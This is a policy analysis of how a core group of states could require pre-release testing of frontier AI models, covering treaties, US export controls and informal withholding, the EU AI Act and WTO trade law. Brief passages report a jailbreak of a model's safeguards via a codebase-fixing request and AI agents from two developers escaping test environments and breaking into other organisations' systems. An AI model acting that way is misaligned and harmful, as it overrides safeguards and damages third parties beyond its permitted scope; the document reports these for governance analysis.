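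Both of Harris's points about such treaties in general apply to MIRI's draft, and the Senate would also be an obstacle to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is currently willing to agree to a halt, and suggest working up to one in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking their AI chips. They would later tell each other in advance about major training runs and releases, before negotiating limits.

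Scher and colleagues also partly address verification. Their inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, because remote methods are still immature. The draft would ban clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 such chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or almost two years, so a developer would gain little by hiding a single small cluster. The harder problem is finding all the large clusters, especially if a government helps conceal them.

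Harris's verification objection is less serious for a treaty that requires tests only before release. A release is public, so other states can ask to see the test results when it happens, without needing to know what every chip in China is doing. But such a treaty would not cover models that a developer used only inside the company or that a government kept secret.

### A coalition of democracies

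*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies that would build a lead in AI and slow rivals by restricting their access to chips. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. If the United States belonged, testers in other member countries could get access to unreleased American models, but only as long as the American government allowed it. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026), a policy advocate reported concern that this government is not "a reliable, good-faith actor".

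Scher and colleagues reject the approach in Amodei's essay, which they class among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". They argue that if only cautious states stop, the others will keep going. In 2025 they estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

A requirement to test models would delay American developers less than a pause would, perhaps by a few weeks for each release. A more serious problem is that Chinese developers would face no such requirement. When they publish a model's weights, anyone in the coalition's countries can download them, and testers there get them no sooner than anyone else. American companies could fairly complain that the coalition had slowed only its own members' developers.

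Limiting the group to democracies would also exclude governments that have already asked for mandatory testing. Chatham House notes that the signatories of the September Call include non-democracies such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Belfield proposes a closer partnership, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Governments would no longer have to ask a developer for access to a model they had helped to build. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, so this plan, too, would not cover Chinese models for a long time.

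### Starting with a general treaty

Willing states might be able to start with a broad treaty and settle the details of testing later. Scholefield and colleagues report that José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend this kind of treaty, called a framework convention, whose parties add specific duties through later protocols. They advise listing the planned protocols and setting dates for negotiating them, because the convention could otherwise remain too vague. They also suggest attracting states by offering members market access and a share of the benefits. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have drawn up a similar plan with nine possible protocols.

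A host state that dislikes mandatory testing could join the convention but not the testing protocol. It could then take part in the discussions without deciding for the others, if the drafters had settled the voting rule for protocols in advance. Without such a rule, a few governments could hold up the work, as three did in 2013 under the UN climate convention, which also has separate protocols.

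Other researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick point to rivalry among the major powers and how long states take to negotiate and ratify an agreement. They expect non-binding agreements and statements of principle to come first. The declarations governments have issued so far support this view, but a small core group could move faster on a treaty if its governments were ready to change their own laws.

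### Keeping outsiders from blocking the treaty

Both versions of MIRI's draft agreement give no vote to states that don't join, and under general treaty law neither needed a clause denying those states a veto. Article I of each version denies them AI chips "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". To remove any doubt, states could specify that their treaty enters into force once any five states have ratified it, and that only parties may vote on its rules or amend it.

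In the table, answers that begin with "in practice" are inferences from how each regime would work.

| Proposal | Who must join before it starts? | Who can stop it? | What tests does it require? | What happens to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states (Trager and others) | Scholefield and colleagues mention no minimum | They mention no voting rule | Licences for large training runs; they mention no specific tests | Certified states restrict trade in AI products with them |
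| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | It could grow from the institutes' network and existing chip controls | In practice, the states that control chip exports | Risk assessment before training; independent tests before release | They cannot import the most advanced chips |
| Market access plan (LaForge and Orr) | PYMNTS mentions no minimum | In practice, host states and developers that withhold models | Pre-deployment testing and independent audits | Their companies must meet the requirements or lose the market |
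| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | No number given, but it needs the United States and China to be effective | No voting rule given for the institutes | Tests during development above a compute threshold, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No penalty given; trade and shared benefits as incentives to join |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China | Either of them | Approval and monitoring of medium-sized training runs; tests to check the limits | No unsupervised AI chips, then sanctions and possibly force |

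## How a non-participating state can obstruct testing

The United States can keep a treaty's testers from getting an American model even if the treaty gives it no vote on testing. American law governs the company that built the model, the staff who know how it works, and any server in the United States that holds it. If the US government forbids the company to share the model, the company cannot cite a treaty the United States never joined as a defense.

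### What the host state controls

Testers in another country can reach an unreleased model only if the developer gives them remote access, sends them a copy or lets them into its offices. The host state can therefore stop a test by pressuring one company, without persuading any other government. It has four main ways to do this.

| Means | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
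| Export controls | Access to a named model by foreigners, abroad or inside the host state | Tests of other models, or of a model whose weights are already public |
| Secrecy rules | Foreign testers learning the host's methods and results | Tests of their own, if the developer gives them the model |
| Conditions in contracts | Sharing by a developer that wants the host's business | Sharing by a developer that can do without it |
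| Informal requests | Sharing by a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government | Sharing by a developer that is willing to refuse |

In August 2026 the White House introduced a classified cybersecurity review for frontier models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Only the participating companies will see the rules, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, an American research group. If American testers found that a model could break into power grid software and classified the finding, the developer's staff could not share it with a Norwegian tester. Norway could test for the capability itself if it had the model, but under the Bletchley testing plan, in which allies mostly rely on the host's tests, it would have no other way to learn of it.

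A host government could also obstruct testing as a customer, for instance by buying a model only if no foreign government sees it first. This is not a documented practice, and Campus Technology reports that the administration has not publicly confirmed any conditions on federal funding or procurement.

### The voluntary arrangements of May 2026

Foreign governments' access to American models depends mostly on promises that the companies can withdraw. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British institute access to their latest models before release, a commitment that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes as voluntary.

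The April 2024 memorandum between the American and British institutes did not turn the promise into a right. According to the government statement in Parallel Parliament (2024), the two institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model".

On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The center works through "voluntary agreements" (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). According to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the three companies also agreed to tests by the British institute. The article gives details of the British arrangement only for Microsoft, which will work with the institute on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards.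 It is less clear what Google and xAI promised Britain, though Google had already let the institute test Gemini 3 before release.

Neither Hatheway nor IT Pro mentions a fixed term, a notice period or a penalty for leaving. Presumably a company can end its arrangement by not offering its next model, or an institute can do so by declining to test. The US government can also interrupt the British arrangements by pressuring the companies, and Britain would probably have no legal remedy.

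The public might not notice if a host state cut off the institute's access to models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), someone in the British parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested. This policy may reassure developers, but it also lets a host state avoid public criticism for cutting off access.

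### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two models that were already on the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received a directive on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the directive did not order a general shutdown.

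The government acted on national security grounds but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

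Much of this is Anthropic's account, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the main point, that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Its letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. Foreign access to Mythos 5 still did not fully return. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic restored access only for a limited group of approved American organisations.

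The directive did not stop testing before release, because the British institute had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But a ban on access by "any foreign national" would have covered British testers, and the Commerce Department could presumably issue a similar directive before the next launch. Such a directive would harm the host less if developers learned to check users' nationality, because American customers could then keep the model while foreign testers lost it.

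### The request to withhold models from Britain

The US government can also get developers to withhold a model without a formal order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July 2026 CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the list of organisations that could use their most restricted models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called the companies' participation "voluntary". But the companies would have found even a polite request hard to refuse, because the Fable 5 directive had come a month earlier.

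On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had not let the British institute test the model first, although it had given similar American organisations access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month.

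Politico reported a likely explanation in late September, which Mint relays in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable if a model is very good at finding software flaws, since whoever gets it first can find those flaws before others do.

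Politico's sources were that official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately reply.

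The evidence for the request is good, but the evidence that it affected Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. It declined to comment on Politico's report. Anthropic probably withheld the model because of the request, but it has not said so.

The request was about who should test first, but making Britain wait could still have prevented it from testing before release. Suppose a developer has a finished model 30 days before release. If the American tests take ten days, the British testers have 20 left. If the American tests take all 30, the British testers have none, even though nobody has refused them access.

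On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters relayed the story the next day, and the president's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, also citing the Telegraph, says that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Neither article quotes an official confirmation or says whether the institute would now receive Mythos 5.1, but the Indian Express reported a British minister as saying that Britain had been given access to test the latest models.

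The institute kept testing during the dispute. De Zoete told the committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published a review of how Mythos 5 had behaved in a cybersecurity test in July. As far as is known, Britain lost early access to one model, and for a few weeks it risked losing early access to others.

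The quick reversal shows that diplomacy can work, at least for a close ally with testers the companies value. But a host state can easily withdraw or repeat an informal request. It doesn't have to publish an order that a company could challenge in court, or explain its reasons to the governments that lose access.

### Testing inside the host state

A core group could send its testers to the developer's offices, so that the model never leaves the country. This might satisfy a host worried about theft, but it does not avoid export controls. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The Fable 5 directive explicitly covered foreign nationals in the United States, so a British tester in San Francisco would have faced the same restriction as one in London.

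The group could instead pay American testers. METR, a non-profit research organisation, gets access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes its findings. Hatheway points out that organisations without such relationships with developers often cannot get full access. Hiring American testers would avoid a ban aimed only at foreigners, but the developer would still have to agree, and the host state could restrict what the testers reported abroad.

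The core group could also rely on the host's own testers. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Other American agencies help review models, so the government can do more than the centre's budget suggests. But other states would still be relying on a small office whose results they might not be allowed to see.

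A plan that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026 would give testing in the United States a more regular procedure. According to TechCentral, developers would submit models to an industry-funded standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body's board would include people from industry, the US government and the open-source community, but the plan gives foreign governments no say. The US government would also keep its export-control powers, so a foreign government that relied on the body could still lose access to a model that had passed its tests.

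### Testing after release

Once a model is on sale, foreign testers can use it as ordinary customers. They can warn their own public and tell the developer about weaknesses. Testing after launch can still help, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and respond to them.

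But a release may not include foreign testers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so no European government could just buy access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had similar trouble getting access to the previous version, Mythos 5. In late May 2026, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, but negotiations over the terms took months, and the American restrictions complicated them further. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. ENISA's access did not cover Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier.

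Testing after release also fails if the host withdraws the model. Testers who were still examining Fable 5 as customers on 12 June would have had to stop, like everyone else. Their governments could require developers that sell in their markets to cooperate before release, but that requirement cannot override an export ban.

### Testing open-weight models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the host state loses most of its power to obstruct testing. Anyone can copy the files, and no authority can then recall them. Testers can also remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without waiting for the developer to supply a version without them.

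Seven willing states could divide the Chinese open-weight models among their institutes and publish comparable results without Beijing's cooperation. This is especially useful because leading Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI favor open release. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and TechCentral reports that he released the company's latest model openly.

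By then, however, everyone else has the model too. If testers find that it can help make a biological weapon, they can warn people and prepare defences, but the developer can't take back the copies. The method also leaves out closed models such as Mythos 5.1. A host state that disliked the results could forbid its companies to publish the weights of their next models, though it could not withdraw weights already published.

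### Building test capacity

A skilled institute gives developers a reason to cooperate. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said in May 2026 that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as the American and British institutes. De Zoete said that "trusted relationships" with developers gave his institute its access. A new institute would have to build that expertise and earn developers' trust.

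It would also cost money, though not much by government standards. The British institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. If seven states split the cost of a similar institute equally, each would pay about £9.4 million a year. They might not need to start from nothing, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to other countries on 30 November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

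Britain could not get Mythos 5.1 before release, even though it had one of the best-funded government testing bodies in the world. Its American counterpart had much less money, but the US government could insist on testing first. More testers would help a core group examine the models it gets, but would not give it authority over a foreign developer.

Narayan argues that Britain should develop more technology itself so that it has a greater say. A core-group member that hosted a frontier developer could require tests under its own law, and could perhaps offer the United States access to that developer's models in exchange for access to American ones. Developing one would take far longer than setting up a laboratory, and the United States could still refuse the exchange.

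## What a core group may require of outsiders

A core group can't make a host state share an unreleased model, but each member can require a foreign company to pass a test before selling in that member's market. The company may decline the test and stay out of that market, and its government has no obligation in either case.

LaForge and Orr's plan for middle powers depends on this kind of market-access condition. The European Union's AI Act already includes one, although the Act doesn't require a government test before release. The main international limits on such conditions come from trade law.

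### The AI Act's duties for foreign developers

The AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country" (*Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text). OpenAI therefore has the same duties as its French competitor, Mistral AI. The strictest duties, which include evaluating a model and reducing serious risks, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

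The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request a developer's documents. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model and request access, including to source code, if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined €900 million.

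*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for access to a model's weights, the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. They can also have the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the AI Act.

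A British or Norwegian tester relying on a voluntary agreement has no such rights. But if the United States banned the export of a model's weights, the developer would have to break American law or risk an EU fine.

### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It wrote to companies in the United States,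 Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. That range would help the EU answer a charge that it singles out American companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. When asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission questioned both companies in October. It later asked for more details, including how many incidents there were and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

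Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg added that the cases could raise tensions with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

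### Models that are still in testing

The Act has a gap in its coverage of pre-deployment testing. According to Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the definition makes it doubtful that this power covers a model its developer has never placed on the market.

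The hacking incidents have brought this into dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission may struggle to defend that reading in court, because a company normally places a product on the market by supplying it to someone, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to the victims of its agents.

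The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that EU rules can cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the processes it is used in are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

A core group could avoid most of this uncertainty by making the test a condition of sale. If a developer had to submit its model 60 days before putting it on sale, the testers would get it because the developer had applied to sell it, and nobody would have to argue about whether the model was already on the market.

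### Is a model a good or a service?

A developer can challenge such a condition in the importing state's courts, but only the developer's own government can bring a case at the WTO. That government would first have to decide which agreement to invoke, because the WTO has separate rules for goods and services.

Which WTO rules apply depends partly on how the developer sells the model. If customers use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's computers, as with most closed frontier models, the developer is almost certainly supplying a service. A robot with a model inside it is a good. WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service, so the status of open-weight models is unclear. In a 2009 dispute over Chinese restrictions on music, the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitments on distributing sound recordings also covered electronic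 distribution, so a service does not fall outside the rules merely because the technology is new.

The OECD points out that the services agreement covers any service, including future ones, but not every member has made specific promises in every sector. A state must treat suppliers from different foreign countries equally in all sectors, apart from exemptions it listed on joining. However, it must treat them as well as it treats its own companies only in sectors where it has promised to. Each state in a core group would therefore have to check its own list of promises.

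The Appellate Body has also held that one measure can fall under both sets of rules. Since a certificate might apply to a chatbot and a robot, drafters would do best to satisfy both sets of rules.

### Equal treatment and technical barriers

A rule can discriminate without mentioning any country. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes flavoured with cloves but allowed menthol ones. Almost all the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and American companies made most of the menthol ones. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that this difference in treatment broke the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers requirements for goods and the tests that check them.

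The same could happen with a compute threshold. Suppose the largest model developed within a core group took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the group required tests only above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If every model above that threshold came from a host state outside the group, that state would ask why the threshold was set there, and the group would need an answer based on risk, such as evidence that dangerous abilities appear at about that scale.

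The agreement on technical barriers also forbids requirements that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose. Those purposes include national security and the protection of human health and safety, which should cover most testing for dangerous capabilities. Foreign applicants must have access to testing on terms no worse than those for local applicants. Governments must normally publish a draft, allow comments and leave time before the rule takes effect. The United States also lost the cigarette case on this last requirement, because it left Indonesia three months when the normal minimum is six.

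Services rules contain fewer demands of this kind. But roughly 70 WTO members have adopted rules on licensing service providers that commit them to objective, transparent criteria and impartial procedures, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*. A core group's members may well be among them.

### The general and security exceptions

A government whose rule breaks one of these duties can still try to justify the rule. The general exceptions for goods and services both cover measures necessary to protect human life or health, which suits tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons. Tests of hacking ability are harder to justify on that ground. For services, a government could rely on the public order exception, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The exceptions for goods don't mention public order,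 so a government would have to show that the hacking endangered lives, for example by shutting down hospitals.

Trade law sets a demanding test for whether a measure is "necessary". WTO judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and then ask whether a milder measure would have done as well. AI evaluation is still immature, which weakens the case that testing is necessary. Preventing a biological attack is clearly important, but the complaining government would argue that the tests do little to prevent one.

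The government must then show that it does not apply the measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". The United States failed this step in 2005, when it defended its laws against online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them to domestic companies that took remote bets on horse races. A core group that exempted its own developers from testing would make the same mistake.

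Each of the WTO's security exceptions lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in a few categories, such as trade in arms, supplies for the military, or measures taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could judge for itself whether such an emergency existed. It found one between Russia and Ukraine, and accepted Russia's transit restrictions. Panels in 2022 found none that could justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

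Testing every commercial model, year after year, would be hard to describe as an emergency measure, so a core group should keep the security exception in reserve and design its rule to pass the ordinary legal tests. If the group did invoke the exception, the United States' own position might help it, because Washington insists that each state alone may judge its security needs and could not easily dispute the group's claim.

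### What the shrimp rulings require

The most useful case for a core group is the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998). American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from shrimp nets as the United States did, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. The Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles and did not rule out making market access depend on another country's policies. The United States lost because of how it had applied the law.

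The judges found several faults. The United States required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions. It even turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country as a whole had no certificate. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate with the four countries that complained. Some Caribbean and western Atlantic countries had three years to adapt, while the four complainants had about four months. Countries that applied for a certificate got no proper hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

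The United States kept the law but applied it differently. It began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and it opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before it could restrict imports. The WTO Appellate Body (2001) ruled that the United States had to make serious efforts in good faith and give exporting countries similar opportunities to negotiate, but did not have to reach an agreement. The judges observed that requiring an agreement would have given any country in the talks a veto over whether the United States could comply with WTO law.

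A core group that wants to restrict untested models should invite the host states to negotiate before its rule takes effect, and keep a record of what it offered them. If the United States attends two rounds of talks and walks out, the group may go ahead. If the group never invites the United States because everyone expects a refusal, its legal position is worse.

The case also bears on late testing, when a model reaches the group's testers only after its release at home. The group could admit only models that had passed a test before their release anywhere in the world. This rule would concern what companies do abroad, as the shrimp law concerned fishing abroad. The judges in 1998 declined to say how far a state's authority extends in general, but noted that the turtles migrated through American waters. A core group could claim a similar link to its own territory, since hackers in one country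 can use a model to attack another. The argument is reasonable, but no WTO ruling has tested it, and a rule limited to sales inside the group would be safer.

### Recognising another state's certificate

If several states require a certificate, developers will want one test to count in all of them. Article VII of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) allows a state to recognise licences and certificates from some countries and not others, which the duty of equal treatment might otherwise forbid. But as Law Insider explains, a state that joins a recognition agreement must give other members an opportunity to negotiate their entry. If a state instead recognises foreign certificates on its own initiative, it must give other members a chance to show that theirs deserve recognition too.

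Under Article VII, the group may refuse to accept certificates from a state that applies if that state's tests are weaker, provided that the group assesses the tests fairly. The group must also tell the WTO about its negotiations early enough for others to express an interest before the main bargaining starts, so seven states could not lawfully draft the whole arrangement in secret and then announce it.

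One complication is that Article VII concerns the licensing and certification of service suppliers, while a test certificate describes a model. The group could deal with this by making a passed test one of the requirements for a developer's licence to supply the service. For goods, the agreement on technical barriers to trade has a similar but softer rule. It requires governments to accept foreign test results when possible, if they are satisfied that the tests are as reliable as their own, and encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition.

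### Trade with outsiders under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went further than a product test. It required its parties to restrict trade with states simply because those states had not joined. From 1990 the parties banned imports of the main chemicals from these states, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They then stopped importing products from these states that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

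The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent, and decided this was impractical. A core group would face the same difficulty if it tried to ban software written with the help of an untested model.

As an exception to the trade bans, parties could trade with a non-party if it had supplied data showing that it fully complied with the protocol's controls and a meeting of the parties found that it did. A state could therefore avoid the bans without joining the protocol.

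Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Its trade bans probably helped, especially with exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. But the parties had also set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs, so it's hard to say how much the bans contributed. Nobody brought a trade case against the bans, so no tribunal has ruled on whether they were lawful.

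The Montreal Protocol is only a partial precedent for frontier AI. It could not enter into force without states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and the United States, a leading producer, was among its strongest supporters. Outsiders therefore risked losing both customers and suppliers. A core group without the United States or China could restrict outsiders' access to its market, but it would have hardly any frontier models to withhold.

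### Twelve states and a developer in a thirteenth

Suppose twelve member states of the WTO forbid the sale of any frontier AI model without a test certificate. A public laboratory in any of the twelve can issue one, and the other eleven accept it. A developer in a thirteenth member state objects, and that state's government prepares a complaint.

In one design, only developers based in the twelve states can get a certificate that is valid in all twelve. Developers based elsewhere have to take a separate test in each market. If a test costs €500,000, an insider pays that once to sell in all twelve markets, while an outsider pays €6 million. Their models may be equally dangerous and differ only in where the developers are based. The twelve would probably lose a legal challenge to this design, and their treaty would be no defence.

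In the other design, any developer can apply to any of the twelve laboratories, and one certificate is valid in all twelve markets. The outsider now pays €500,000, like everyone else. It may complain that it has already passed a test at home, and its government can ask the twelve states to recognise that test. If the home test covers hacking and biology but not autonomous behaviour, the twelve could accept those results and test only for autonomous behaviour. Refusing to consider the home test at all would be hard to justify.

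| Question for the drafters | Likely to fail | Likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take the test? | Foreign developers only, or a threshold that happens to miss local ones | Every developer whose model poses the risk |
| Whose certificate counts? | Only those of the twelve, for good | Any that gives comparable assurance |
| Can other states join? | No, the list is closed | Yes, on published conditions |
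| What if the developer's state stays out? | The twelve ban its models, even ones that pass | Each model succeeds or fails on its own results |
| Did the twelve negotiate first? | Only with friendly states | They made a serious offer to every state affected |
| How much notice do developers get? | Three years for insiders and four months for outsiders | The same for all, and at least six months |
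| What happens after a refusal? | No reasons and no appeal | Written reasons and an appeal |

The fourth question is a problem for proposals to certify states instead of companies, such as those of Trager and Belfield. If the twelve rejected a model that had passed every test because its home state had no certified regime, they would repeat what the United States did when it barred uncertified countries' shrimp even if it was caught in turtle-safe nets. An exception for outsiders that meet the standard without joining, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would make such a regime easier to defend.

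The case is harder if the thirteenth state forbids its developers to show unreleased models to foreign testers, because a developer there then can't get a certificate however safe its model is. The twelve can reasonably blame that state's law rather than their own, as long as they have offered another way to test the model. They could send their testers to the developer's offices, or accept results from a laboratory in the thirteenth state that they had inspected. If that state refused both offers, or classified the results so that nobody else could check them, the twelve could probably keep the model out.

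Even a strong complaint might not produce a final ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that loses before a panel can appeal anyway and leave the case undecided. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. If the thirteenth state were the United States, it might bypass the WTO and put tariffs on the twelve states' exports.

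## Arguments for and against requiring every state's consent

A core group of states can comply with every trade rule and still face the objection that it should not have acted without the others. Some critics consider rules on frontier AI illegitimate unless every state has agreed to them. Others consider the rules useless unless the states that host the developers take part. Answering one objection may not answer the other, because a fair rule can still fail to reduce the danger.

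### The legitimacy argument

The argument from legitimacy has three premises:

1. Frontier AI endangers people in every state.
2. People whom a technology endangers should have a say in the rules for it.
3. Having a say includes a right to refuse.

If all three are true, the seven willing states in the ten-state case are not allowed to adopt a testing treaty until A, B and J agree. This goes well beyond the ordinary rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it, because the three opponents could stop the seven from binding themselves.

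Some people who build the technology support the first premise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Others doubt that the danger is that great, so they have less reason to demand worldwide agreement.

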